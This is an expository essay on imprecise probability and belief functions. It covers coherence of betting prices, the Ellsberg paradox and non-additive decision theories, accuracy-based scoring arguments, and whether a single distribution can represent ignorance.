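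In symbols, let v(A) be 1 if A turns out true and 0 if not. Prices b are coherent if, for any events A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ and any amounts m, s₁, …, sₙ that are not negative, there is some outcome in which

s₁(v(A₁) − b₁) + … + sₙ(v(Aₙ) − bₙ) − m(v(A₀) − b₀) ≥ 0.

Setting m to 0 gives the condition of avoiding sure loss. In the example, buying red and black and subtracting "red or black" comes to −5 cents whatever happens, so the prices are incoherent.

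Walley's central result is that buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lower probabilities of some credal set. To prove one direction, suppose the prices are the lowest probabilities in a credal set and the sum above is negative in every outcome. Some member of the set gives A₀ its lowest probability, b₀. Under that distribution, the last term has an expected value of zero. Every other term has an expected value of at least zero, because every member gives each event at least its stated price. So the sum has an expected value of at least zero, which is impossible if it is negative in every outcome.

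The other direction starts with coherent prices and the set of all probability distributions that give each event at least its price. If every distribution in this set gave A₀ more than b₀, then by a standard theorem on linear inequalities, buying an A₀ ticket at some price above b₀ would do at least as well in every outcome as some package of purchases the agent already accepts. The agent's price for A₀ would then be too low, which contradicts coherence. So some distribution in the set gives A₀ exactly b₀. For the agent with buying prices of 20 cents on A and on not-A, the credal set contains every distribution that gives A a probability between 0.2 and 0.8.

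Additivity therefore came from the two-way prices, not from the need to avoid sure loss. Some situations do impose two-way prices. If an agent must post one price per ticket and let a competent opponent choose whether to buy or sell at that price, it should post additive prices. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even then, the posted prices need not be the agent's degrees of belief. The transferable belief model relies on this distinction, since it turns masses into probabilities only when it is time to bet.

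Walley's conditions also put no limit on caution. An agent that pays nothing for any ticket unless it is certain to win is perfectly coherent, and it will turn down a great many good bets. (Whether a cautious agent can lose out over a sequence of choices is a separate question, which belongs with decision rules.)

### Can bets tell belief functions from other lower probabilities?

Every belief function is the lower probability of a credal set, so it satisfies both of Walley's conditions as a list of buying prices. The French decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray found another way to make belief functions safe. His bets keep the two-way prices, but a ticket pays only if what people eventually learn is enough to establish it. If people learn only that the ball is not red, the "black or yellow" ticket pays and the separate black and yellow tickets do not. The agent that bought the "black or yellow"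 ticket for 67 cents and gave away the other two then gains 33 cents, so the Dutch book no longer guarantees a loss. Jaffray proved that two-way prices for such bets avoid sure loss exactly when they are given by some belief function.

An agent's bets may not reveal which kind of belief it has. In the three-horse race, the lower probabilities (0 for each horse and 1/2 for each pair) fit no belief function. But suppose the agent quotes prices only for the pairs. A belief function with a mass of 1/4 on each horse and 1/4 on the set of all three also gives 1/2 to each pair, so the prices pass both Jaffray's test and Walley's. Corsi and colleagues prove that whenever there are at least three possible outcomes, there is some selection of events for which the prices do not reveal the difference.

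The difference appears when the agent also quotes its price of 0 for each horse. Under Jaffray's rules, it would buy the three pair tickets for $1.50 and give away a ticket on every horse. If people learn who won, two of the pair tickets pay it a dollar each and one of the single tickets costs it a dollar, so it loses 50 cents. If they learn less, it loses at least that much.

Corsi and colleagues conclude that coherence has limited power to tell the theories apart, though this seems to be due more to the short list of tickets than to betting itself. In *Scoring Rules for Belief Functions and Imprecise Probabilities*, Corsi, Flaminio and Hosni found that penalties for inaccurate forecasts do separate the theories in the race. They suspect this is because the test for imprecise probabilities also requires a forecast for each single outcome.

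### Savage's axioms and the bets on the urn

All these arguments measure belief in dollars, and someone who values a second dollar less than the first will not keep trading at the same price. The statistician Leonard Savage avoided this problem in 1954 by starting from preferences. In his theory, an act assigns a result to every state of the world, and the agent ranks acts. Informally, Savage proved that if the ranking obeys six axioms, there is exactly one probability measure that, combined with some utility function, always gives the higher expected utility to the act the agent prefers. One axiom is that the ranking is complete and transitive. Another is that which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.

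The axiom that matters most here is the sure-thing principle, which Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, state along with the other five. Write (f, h) for the act that gives the results of f if an event E happens and the results of h if it does not. Then for every event E and all acts f, g, h and k:

(f, h) is at least as good as (g, h) if and only if (f, k) is at least as good as (g, k).

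The principle rests on the idea that two acts with the same results outside E can differ only if E happens, so the results they share should not affect the choice between them. Savage knew of no other principle of decision that people accept so readily, except possibly the one about ranking.

Ellsberg tested it with four bets on the urn of 30 red balls and 60 black and yellow ones:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
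|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II and also prefer IV to III. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and bets III and IV are the same two bets with $100 on yellow instead. By the sure-thing principle, I is at least as good as II if and only if III is at least as good as IV, so someone who prefers I to II cannot also prefer IV to III without violating the principle.

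No probabilities fit these choices. Preferring I to II requires P(red) > P(black). Preferring IV to III requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and so P(black) > P(red). Dislike of risk can't explain the pattern, because there are only two prizes and the argument works for any utilities that rank $100 above nothing.

The usual explanation is that people prefer known chances. Bet I wins with probability 1/3 and bet IV with probability 2/3, while the chance of winning is anywhere from 0 to 2/3 for bet II and from 1/3 to 1 for bet III. Adding $100 on yellow therefore makes the bet on black independent of the unknown proportion and the bet on red dependent on it.

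### Representation theorems for non-additive beliefs

In 1989 the economist David Schmeidler published one theorem for agents with such preferences, and Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler published another. Both allow an act's results to be lotteries with known odds, so acts can be mixed. For example, a half-and-half mixture of a bet on black and a bet on yellow gives a 50% chance of $100 if the ball is black or yellow. In this setting, expected utility requires independence, the axiom that an act f is at least as good as an act g if and only if a mixture of f with any third act h is at least as good as the same mixture of g with h. Independence implies the sure-thing principle, so anyone with Ellsberg's preferences violates independence.

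The urn suggests a reason to violate it. A bet on black wins with a probability somewhere between 0 and 2/3, and so does a bet on yellow, but the half-and-half mixture wins with a probability of exactly 1/3. Mixing has hedged one unknown against the other. Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with two axioms that make room for hedging:

- **Certainty independence.** The independence rule holds when h gives the same result in every state, since mixing with such an act hedges nothing.
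- **Uncertainty aversion.** If f is at least as good as g, then any mixture of f and g is at least as good as g.

An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms and the remaining ones, which expected utility shares, exactly when the agent follows the maximin rule for some utility function and some credal set. Given that rule, the preferences determine the set uniquely. Machina and Siniscalchi apply the rule to the urn. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0, the lowest expected utilities of bets I to IV are 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so the agent prefers I to II and IV to III, which is Ellsberg's pattern.

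Schmeidler's own theorem keeps independence only for acts that cannot hedge each other, meaning that whenever one act does better in one state than in another, the other act does not do worse there. Beliefs then take the form of a capacity, which gives each event a number from 0 to 1 that never falls when the event grows, but need not be additive. Calculating expected value by multiplying each payoff by its state's number and adding the results can go wrong with a capacity. If red, black and yellow each had the number 1/2, this method would value an act that pays 7, 8 and 9 at 12, which is more than the value of an act that pays 10 whatever happens.

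Schmeidler's solution is the Choquet integral. It begins with the best result and weights each further result by how much the capacity rises when the event grows to include it. For example, let the capacity be 1/3 for red, 1/6 each for black and yellow, 2/3 for "black or yellow", and 1/2 for red together with either of the others. If utility is just money, an act that pays $100 on black, $40 on red and nothing on yellow is worth

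100 × 1/6 + 40 × (1/2 − 1/6) = $30.

With the same capacity and utilities of 1 and 0, bets I to IV are worth 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 and 2/3, so this agent also has Ellsberg's preferences.

The two theorems overlap. Schmeidler's agent is averse to uncertainty exactly when its capacity v is convex, meaning that v(E or F) + v(E and F) is at least v(E) + v(F) for any events E and F. Every belief function is convex. For a convex capacity, the Choquet integral gives the same values as the maximin rule applied to all the distributions that give each event a probability at least as high as its capacity. In the example, these are the distributions that give red a probability of 1/3 and black a probability from 1/6 to 1/2.

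Maximin and non-additive capacities have representation theorems too, so such a theorem does not by itself favour probability, and the argument has to be about the axioms. Preferences also do not reveal beliefs without an assumption about how the agent decides. Machina and Siniscalchi describe an agent that considers every division of the 60 black and yellow balls possible and gives the worst case a weight of 2/3 and the best case 1/3. When betting on the urn, it behaves exactly like a maximin agent that is sure that at least 2/9 of all the balls are black and at least 2/9 are yellow.

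Both theorems also keep Savage's requirement that the agent rank every pair of acts, which Walley's agent does not meet. When offered an A ticket for 50 cents, it prefers neither buying nor declining. An indifferent agent would prefer to buy if the price dropped by a cent, but Walley's agent would still be undecided. The philosopher Mark Kaplan argues that indecision is sometimes obligatory, because an agent that ranks every pair of acts on little evidence is not giving that evidence its due. His argument is reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on imprecise probabilities.

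### Are Ellsberg's preferences a mistake?

A Bayesian can answer that people who choose I and IV have made a mistake. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave the standard argument in 1961. Someone who prefers I to II and IV to III should presumably prefer a fair coin toss between I and IV to one between II and III. But whatever colour the ball is, either toss gives a 50% chance of $100. The two tosses are therefore equally good, so the person must give up one of the original preferences.

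Gilboa and Schmeidler reject the step introduced by "presumably". The uncertainties in bets II and III offset each other, so tossing a coin to choose between them removes the ambiguity that made each unattractive alone. A maximin agent values both tosses at 1/2 and is indifferent between them, without contradiction. Raiffa's argument shows what the agent gives up, but it works only for someone who already accepts independence.

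Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein offer another diagnosis, that people are applying a sensible habit in the wrong place. Someone who offers you a bet usually has an advantage over you, they suggest, and people choose as if the experimenter could rig the urn. An agent with ordinary probabilities could make Ellsberg's choices if it had that suspicion. But it could protect itself against rigging by tossing a coin to choose between black and yellow, which gives a 1/3 chance of winning however the experimenter filled the urn. So ambiguity gives no reason to prefer a bet on red to a free choice between the other two colours.

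Some of the experiments reviewed by Machina and Siniscalchi favour the mistake theory. Aversion to the ambiguous bets shrinks substantially, though not completely, when people price each bet separately instead of comparing them side by side. Yoram Halevy found that people who correctly reduced two-stage lotteries with known odds to single ones typically showed no aversion to ambiguity, and getting known odds wrong is an error on any theory. Other experiments, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that the pattern is rarer than people used to think.

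How many people make a choice, and why, does not settle whether a careful agent may make it. Ellsberg was more interested in people who kept their preferences after considering the conflict with the axioms, some cheerfully and others with regret. Savage was one of them when Ellsberg last tested him. They may all have been wrong, but calling their choice a slip does not show that they were, and the choice did not expose them to a sure loss.

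## Are non-additive beliefs bound to be less accurate?

Even if an agent refuses to bet, its beliefs can be closer to the truth or further from it. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a penalty for weather forecasts that also measures this distance. If a forecaster gives a claim the number x, the penalty is (1 − x)² if the claim is true and x² if it is false. The penalties for several claims are added together.

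The agent from the last section gives 0.2 to A and 0.2 to not-A. Its Brier penalty is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 whether A is true or false. If it had given 0.5 to each, its penalty would have been 0.50 either way. One set of credences accuracy-dominates another when its penalty is lower whatever turns out to be true. Under the Brier score, every non-additive set of credences is dominated by some additive set, and no additive set is dominated.

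### Why the additive credences win

A point in a square can represent an agent's credence in A (horizontal axis) and in not-A (vertical axis). The truth is the corner (1, 0) if A is true and the corner (0, 1) if A is false, and the Brier penalty is the squared distance to that corner. Additive credences lie on the line between the two corners. A perpendicular from any point off the line meets it at a point that is, by Pythagoras, closer to both corners, so its Brier penalty is lower whether A is true or false. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane 2011) gives the example of credences (0.6, 0.7), which move to (0.45, 0.55). The penalty falls from 0.65 to 0.605 if A is true and from 0.45 to 0.405 if it is false. An agent whose credences are already on the line can get closer to one corner only by moving away from the other.

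The same picture works for any finite list of events. Each possible outcome is a corner, with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every event that doesn't. The weighted averages of these corners are exactly the additive credences, and they fill a solid with flat faces. For any point outside the solid, the nearest point in the solid is closer to every corner. De Finetti proved this and also that the undominated credences are exactly those safe from Dutch books.

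De Finetti came to prefer penalties to bets because bets invite strategy. A bookmaker who thinks a ticket is worth 50 cents, but expects the customer to value it at 75, will post a price of 70. A forecaster has no customer to outwit. If its probability is p and it reports x, its expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when x = p. A penalty that a forecaster expects to minimise only by reporting its actual probabilities is called a strictly proper scoring rule. There are infinitely many of them, and Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, worked out when another one can take the place of the Brier score in de Finetti's argument. If the rule is finite and continuous, some additive forecast dominates every non-additive one.

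In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce turned this into an argument about belief itself. De Finetti's forecaster incurs a penalty for inaccuracy, whereas Joyce held that the purpose of degrees of belief is to be accurate, so a dominated agent is irrational even if it never faces a penalty. Critics reply that beliefs should also fit the evidence, which may conflict with the pursuit of accuracy. Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, answers that accuracy is surely what matters most in some cases, such as a program that makes economic forecasts.

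### Lindley's argument

In 1982 the statistician Dennis Lindley tried to avoid relying on a particular penalty. Molinari lists Lindley's assumptions: the penalties for separate claims add up, a rational agent's numbers are undominated, one fixed number stands for certain truth and another for certain falsehood, and the penalty changes smoothly with the number. Lindley did not require the scoring rule to be proper.

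Let f(x, 1) be the penalty for giving x to a true claim and f(x, 0) the penalty for giving x to a false one, and let f′ be the rate at which each changes with x. An agent gives x to A and y to not-A. Raising x lowers its total penalty if A is true and raises the total if A is false, and lowering y does the same. If these two moves trade one total against the other at different rates, the agent can combine one move with the reverse of the other and lower both totals. So its numbers are undominated only if the rates match:

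f′(x, 1) / f′(x, 0) = f′(y, 0) / f′(y, 1).

Now define a rescaling

P(x) = f′(x, 0) / (f′(x, 0) − f′(x, 1)).

The matching condition rearranges to P(x) + P(y) = 1. Lindley derived the product rule in a similar way, so P rescales any undominated numbers into probabilities. For the Brier score, P(x) = x. With cubes instead of squares in the penalty, P(x) = x²/(x² + (1 − x)²).

Like Cox's theorem, Lindley's argument shows only that degrees of belief must be rescalable to probabilities, and it rules out the same alternatives. The belief function for Ellsberg's urn, which assigns 0 to "black" and 1/3 to "not black", gets a Brier penalty of 1.11 if the ball is black and 0.44 if it isn't. The equal split, which assigns 1/3 and 2/3, gets a lower penalty in both cases, 0.89 and 0.22.

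In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, Lindley (1987) challenged defenders of the alternatives to name anything their methods could do that probability could not do better. He supported the challenge with examples from fuzzy logic and belief functions. The challenge is much broader than the theorem, which only concerns how a list of single numbers scores.

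### Disguised probabilities and other logics

*On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems* (Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers, 1991) showed that large classes of belief functions are admissible, meaning that they are undominated under at least one reasonable penalty. Many of the measures used in fuzzy logic are also admissible, and possibility measures are limits of admissible ones. Lindley's earlier conclusion that all belief functions and possibility measures are inadmissible was therefore too sweeping.

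The agent that stores the square of each probability shows how this can happen. Its numbers are a belief function. If a die is rolled twice and each set of faces is assigned the chance that exactly those faces come up, the belief in "even" is the chance that both rolls are even, which is 0.25. When the Brier score is applied to the square roots of the agent's numbers, nothing dominates them. Storing the k-th root of each probability instead gives numbers that approach a possibility measure as k grows. If two exclusive claims have the numbers a and b, the claim that one of them is true gets (aᵏ + bᵏ)^(1/k). For 0.8 and 0.5 this is 0.94 when k is 2 and 0.801 when k is 10, so it approaches the maximum, 0.8.

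These measures avoid being dominated because they are probabilities on an unusual scale, whereas the urn's belief function is not a rescaled probability and is still dominated. So the result corrects Lindley but doesn't much help someone who wants to use belief functions to express ignorance.

A more damaging result of theirs is that some admissible measures cannot be turned into probabilities at all if the total penalty need not be the sum of the penalties for separate claims. Someone might reject summing, for instance, because they think one large error is worse than several small ones with the same total. Adding penalties is natural for a forecaster's record over a hundred days, but it is less obviously right for A and not-A, which are two sides of one question. An argument for additive beliefs is therefore at least open to suspicion if it depends on additive penalties.

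Molinari changes the logic instead. Suppose a statement can be true, false or neither, and an ideal agent would give credence 1 to truths and 0 to everything else. If "this person is tall" is neither true nor false, the ideal credences in it and its negation are both 0. This adds (0, 0) to the square's two ideal corners, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the undominated credences fill the triangle between the three. The credences (0.2, 0.2) lie inside it. Their squared error is still 0.68 if the statement is true or false, against 0.50 for (0.5, 0.5), but only 0.08 against 0.50 if it is neither. Molinari proves that in a family of such logics, undominated credences must still transform into probabilities, though of a non-classical kind.

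The urn's belief function is still ruled out. In Molinari's logics, an ideal agent that gives 0 to two claims also gives 0 to "one or the other". The same is true of averages of ideal credences, so an agent with no belief in black and none in yellow can't have a belief of 2/3 in "black or yellow".

### Do the penalties presuppose probability?

Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, rejects all proofs that beliefs must be probabilities, on the grounds that this conclusion is not a truth of logic. A valid proof therefore needs premises at least as strong as the conclusion, so one should always be able to find the assumption of probability among them. Cox's premise that the number for A fixes the number for not-A would be an example.

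Norton finds the accuracy argument's assumption of additivity in its choice of penalty. The Brier score uses an exponent of 2, and changing it to 2.01 or 1.99 is enough to make the dominating credences non-additive when there are more than two outcomes. They add up to more than 1 if the exponent is above 2, and to less than 1 if it is between 1 and 2. With 28 outcomes and an exponent of 4, the best equal credence is 1/4 for each outcome, for a total of 7. With at least three outcomes and an exponent of 1 or less, the best equal credence is 0. Norton concludes that the bare idea of accuracy settles very little.

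For exponents above 1, Lindley has an answer. With an exponent of 4, the rescaling turns 1/4 into

(1/4)³ / ((1/4)³ + (3/4)³) = 1/28,

which is the ordinary probability of one outcome in 28. Norton's strange totals come from the scale. Lindley's smoothness conditions exclude the exponents of 1 or less, which may look like fine-tuning to a sceptic, though a penalty that favours disbelieving every possible outcome is a peculiar measure of accuracy.

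Strictly proper rules face a sharper version of the charge. *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (2021) defines them as rules under which an agent whose credences are probabilities must expect those credences to score better than any others. The definition doesn't require this for non-additive credences, and Norton quotes the philosophers Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew, who ask why only probabilities should have this guarantee. Norton adds that if an agent has weights of 0.2 on A and 0.2 on not-A, and uses them to calculate its expected Brier penalty, it minimises that penalty by reporting 0.5 for each, so the rule gives it an incentive to misreport its beliefs.

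A fair reply starts from known chances. An agent that knows a lottery has 28 equally likely tickets should be able to report 1/28 for each without expecting another report to score better. This is a reason to want a proper rule, and it doesn't assume that all beliefs are probabilities. Once adopted, the rule also counts against the belief function for the urn. Norton's general thesis proves less than it seems to. The premises of every valid argument are at least as strong as its conclusion, but we can still find them more obvious. The accuracy argument still needs a premise about which penalties are reasonable, though, and accuracy alone doesn't supply it.

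### Is a lower probability an estimate?

Leitgeb and Pettigrew defend numerical penalties by saying that a degree of belief is the agent's best estimate of a truth value, where truth is 1 and falsehood is 0. Walley interprets a lower probability only as a buying price, not as an estimate of a truth value. Scoring the lower probability of 0 for "black" in the urn example as an estimate treats the agent as certain that the ball is not black, although the agent's upper probability for "black" is 2/3.

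This seems to me the right response to the dominance argument on behalf of belief functions and credal sets, but it has a price.

If the two bounds are not separate estimates, a grader has to score the whole interval, and no ordinary score does this properly.

### No proper score for intervals

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of rain between 50% and 70%. Seidenfeld and colleagues start with a lenient rule, under which the penalty for an interval from p to q is (1 − q)² if it rains and p² if it doesn't. The forecaster then does best by always saying "0% to 100%", which has no penalty. Adding the width of the interval to the penalty overcorrects. The interval from 25% to 75% then gets a penalty of 1/16 + 1/2 = 9/16 whether or not it rains, while a flat 50% gets only 1/4, so nobody would report the interval.

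Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no continuous, real-valued score for intervals is strictly proper, so no adjustment will work. Counting dimensions shows why. An interval has two ends, so the possible forecasts fill a two-dimensional region. Each forecast also has two penalties, one for rain and one for no rain, which together give a point in a plane. If two different intervals have the same pair of penalties, the forecaster has no reason to report its own interval rather than the other. If no two do, a theorem of topology implies that the penalty pairs fill a small disc around the pair for any given interval. At some point in that disc both penalties are lower, so another interval does better whether or not it rains. Precise forecasts avoid this problem because their penalty pairs form only a curve, along which every reduction in one penalty can raise the other.

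Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, extended the result to any finite number of propositions and to belief functions on finite sets, and asked which assumption to give up. Dropping continuity doesn't help much, since the score would have to be discontinuous almost everywhere. Allowing infinite penalties doesn't help either. Joyce, who accepts imprecise beliefs, would give up the idea that their inaccuracy is a single number. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would instead give up strictness, so that an agent must find its own beliefs acceptable but could find others acceptable too.

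Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove that, under some modest further conditions, the penalty for an interval always equals the penalty for one precise number inside it. If a score uses the midpoint, for instance, "0% to 100%" and "exactly 50%" always get the same penalty. The penalties must match because if an interval did worse than some precise number whatever happened, its holder would have to reject it, and if it always did better, the holder of the precise number would have to reject that. They accept that accuracy gives no reason to be imprecise. They think the reason is the quality of the evidence, which differs between someone who has tossed a coin many times and someone who has never seen it. Pettigrew and Leitgeb conclude instead that we should give up imprecise beliefs.

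### Eliciting the two ends separately

Seidenfeld and colleagues found a way round their own theorem by using two penalties. The first depends only on the lower end, x, and is (1 − x)² if it rains and 1 + x² if it doesn't. Because of the extra 1, the forecaster's expected penalty is worst under the lowest probability of rain in its credal set. A forecaster that follows the maximin rule therefore minimises its worst expected penalty by reporting that lowest probability. The second penalty moves the extra 1 to the case of rain and elicits the upper end in the same way.

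The two penalties must not be added. If they are, a forecaster with no idea at all receives a total penalty of 2 for honestly reporting "0% to 100%" but only 1.5 for reporting "exactly 50%", whatever happens. Adding them lets the forecaster hedge one penalty against the other, much as mixing bets on black and yellow did. The solution is to rank reports lexicographically, using the second penalty only to break ties on the first.

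This is awkward for anyone who wants to train an imprecise forecaster, because training usually means lowering one number, the average penalty over many examples. The repair also won't teach a forecaster to have an interval. The extra 1 depends on the weather and not on the forecast, so apart from it both penalties are the plain Brier score, and a program that adjusts its reports to lower its average penalty on past data will move both ends of the interval to the same observed frequency. The repair can still elicit an interval from a forecaster that already reasons from the worst case.

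In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (2025), Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues instead kept an ordinary strictly proper score for single numbers and asked which forecasts the agent finds acceptable. Which ones it accepts depends on its decision rule. An example is a coin from a factory that makes only two kinds, one that lands heads a quarter of the time and one that lands heads three quarters of the time.

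| Decision rule | Acceptable forecasts for heads |
|---|---|
| E-admissibility: best under at least one distribution in the set | 1/4 and 3/4 |
| Walley's rule: no rival is better under every distribution | everything from 1/4 to 3/4 |
| Maximin, with the Brier score | 1/2 only |

E-admissibility recovers the set exactly, including any gaps, under any strictly proper score. The gaps can matter because, if two experts both think that two events are independent but disagree about how likely each is, a mixture of their opinions can make the events dependent, which neither expert believes. Maximin gives a single number that depends on the score. Under another strictly proper score in the paper, the same agent would report about 0.58.

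The method recovers a set of forecasts, but each penalty still applies to one forecast at a time. An agent that submits a single number reveals only one member of its set, and the score gives it no incentive to list the others. The method also doesn't rank forecasters. To compare a forecaster that says "50% to 70%" with one that says "60%", a grader has to decide how much to penalize the extra width, which depends on how the forecast will be used.

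## Can a single probability distribution express ignorance?

Even if accuracy gives no reason to prefer an interval to a number, the state of the evidence might. An agent that uses a single distribution has to assign every event a probability, even when it has almost no evidence. Critics of probabilism argue that no assignment of probabilities can express complete ignorance.

### Dividing up the possibilities

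The traditional choice is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. But the probabilities then depend on how one divides the possibilities. Dubois and Prade give the example of someone who knows nothing about a horse race. This person gives a probability of 1/2 to horse number 4 winning, because it either will or won't, and gives 1/2 to an even-numbered horse winning for the same reason. Since 4 is even, the probability that some other even-numbered horse wins is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, which rules out horse number 2 without any evidence against it.

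The standard reply is to list the horses first. If there are eight, horse 4 gets 1/8 and the even-numbered horses together get 1/2, and these probabilities are consistent. Dubois and Prade answer that the builder of an expert system often doesn't have the full list and can't start again whenever a new possibility turns up. Someone who doesn't know the number of runners might list three possibilities: horse 4 wins, another even-numbered horse wins, or an odd-numbered horse wins. Giving each 1/3 makes an even winner twice as likely as an odd one, for no reason. Adding an entry for "anything else" doesn't help, because nobody has grounds for thinking it exactly as probable as each named entry.

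A complete list may not be enough either. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, takes an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and that is all anyone knows about it. The probability that a cube's side is at most half a metre is 1/2 if one spreads probability evenly over lengths, 1/4 if over face areas, and 1/8 if over volumes. One possible solution is to apply the principle only to the quantity that explains the others, such as a setting on the machine, but that requires knowing how the factory works.

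The belief function for complete ignorance avoids the problem because it gives every uncertain event a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, however the possibilities are divided. The credal set that contains every distribution gives the same bounds.

These examples count against the principle of indifference more than against probability, since the probability axioms don't require equal probabilities. An agent could think that horse 4 has a 3% chance. But if it has no evidence about the race, it needs some other basis for the 3%.

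### Two coins with a probability of 1/2

Dubois and Prade also compare a coin that nobody has examined with one that has landed heads and tails equally often in a million tosses. An agent may give heads a probability of 1/2 in both cases and be equally unsure about the next toss, but it knows less about the unexamined coin. More tosses could reduce its uncertainty about that coin but hardly affect its uncertainty about the tested one. A program that explains its conclusions should be able to tell the user which situation it is in. A belief function gives heads and tails 0 each for the unexamined coin and 1/2 each for the tested one.

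A defender of single distributions can make the same distinction with a distribution over probabilities. Let the coin's bias be its chance of landing heads, and suppose the agent starts with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, its probability for heads on the next toss is

(h + 1)/(n + 2).

Before any tosses, the agent's credence in heads is 1/2, and after three heads in a row it is 4/5. If the agent first sees a million evenly divided tosses, three more heads move its credence only from 0.5 to 0.5000015. Philosophers call a probability resilient when new evidence changes it this little. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that resilience and the agent's beliefs about the coin's bias already reflect how much evidence the agent has, so its credence in heads doesn't have to.

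The same idea explains an example in Clifton's *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, where a friend says the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.50496847. Clifton expects readers to find this silly and conclude that beliefs shouldn't be so precise. One reader replied that the extra digits suggest a very narrow distribution over probabilities, which would be unreasonable. An ordinary "0.5" might be the average of a distribution whose middle half lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

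A single distribution can therefore treat the two coins differently. But the agent now needs a distribution over biases, and the same problem arises in choosing it. If every bias is equally likely, then so is every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100. The probability of fewer than 17 heads is therefore 17/101, slightly more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce, whom Carr quotes, asks whether someone who knows nothing about the coin has grounds for preferring a bet on fewer than 17 heads to a bet on rolling a one. Another common starting distribution, due to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives more weight to strongly biased coins. Both distributions initially give heads a probability of 1/2, but after three tosses that all land heads, Jeffreys's gives 7/8 and the even one gives 4/5.

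Refusing to choose a starting distribution doesn't solve the problem either. Gong and Meng (2021) point out in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* that an agent that begins with no prior information and updates every distribution in its credal set learns nothing from data, however informative. To learn about the coin, an agent has to rule out some starting distributions in advance.

### Considerations that cannot be weighed

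DiGiovanni's main argument concerns questions on which there is plenty of evidence but no clear way to weigh it. One example is whether a pause in AI development would lower the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction. A pause might let safety research catch up and give institutions time to prepare. It might also come too early for the research to be useful, allow computing power to accumulate for a sudden jump afterwards, or restrain only the more careful developers. Someone could study these considerations for a long time without concluding that either side is stronger or that the two are equally strong.

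A little extra evidence can distinguish these two states. Nearly 34,000 people have signed an open letter in favour of a pause. Suppose an agent gives some weight to their opinion, and the number rises to 40,000. An agent that had found the two sides exactly balanced should now lean towards a pause. DiGiovanni's agent is still undecided, as Walley's was when the price of a ticket dropped by a cent. Every distribution in its credal set has become slightly more favourable to a pause, but some still give "a pause lowers the risk" a probability below 1/2 and others a probability above 1/2.

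A distribution over probabilities can't reproduce this. It has an average, however spread out it is. If that average is exactly 1/2, any favourable evidence, however slight, raises it above 1/2. Resilience only affects how far the average moves.

DiGiovanni argues against giving each distribution in the set a weight and taking the average. On this view, each distribution represents one way of weighing the considerations, and the agent is undecided because it can't rank these ways. If forced to name a number, the agent might prefer 0.45 to 0.65, but even the best number isn't necessarily better than declining to give one. Equal weights make sense for the two sides of a coin because the sides are symmetrical, but different ways of weighing arguments usually aren't.

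The record of forecasters is some evidence for precise numbers. The best of them do much better than chance on geopolitical questions, and Gregory Lewis, a critic of imprecision, argues that their success should make people trust their own guesses more about which actions do good. DiGiovanni answers that nobody has a comparable record for the far future, and that three decimal places aren't necessarily informative just because two are. Both points seem right, but the forecasters' success does show that a number can be informative even if it feels arbitrary to the person who gives it, and that feeling is a large part of the case for imprecision.

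*For Bayesians, rational modesty requires imprecision* (2015) gives a reason that doesn't depend on this feeling. The philosopher Gordon Belot showed that a Bayesian with a single distribution must be certain beforehand of getting some problems right, even though, intuitively, no method of forming beliefs is likely to get them right. This objection also applies to an agent with a distribution over distributions, since these average out to a single distribution, but it doesn't extend neatly to agents with credal sets.

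### Are the ends of the interval arbitrary?

Carr argues that the complaint about arbitrary numbers also applies to imprecise probability. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste, and you have to decide how confident to be that the next object will be toothpaste. It is hard to defend 0.44 over 0.78. But someone who answers "between 0.2 and 0.8" has two numbers to defend instead of one, and has to explain why the upper end isn't 0.80001.

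Carr considers three ways to defend intervals. The first is to allow that several intervals are reasonable, but a defender of precise credences can also say that several numbers are reasonable. The second is to say that the right interval is always "between 0 and 1" unless one knows the chances. Almost every uncertain belief would then have that interval, and no one could be more confident of one hypothesis than of another. The third is to blur the interval's edges by giving less weight to probabilities near its ends. Carr argues that these weights are just the agent's credences about which probability its evidence supports. The credal set, which was meant to replace a single distribution, would then be a distribution over probabilities.

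Carr argues that even if the evidence doesn't support any particular probability, it doesn't follow that an agent's belief should be imprecise. Suppose you promise to pay someone £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers to a lecture, and the trousers are a borderline case of neon yellow. It may be indeterminate whether you owe the money, but that doesn't give you a duty to pay it in some indeterminate way.

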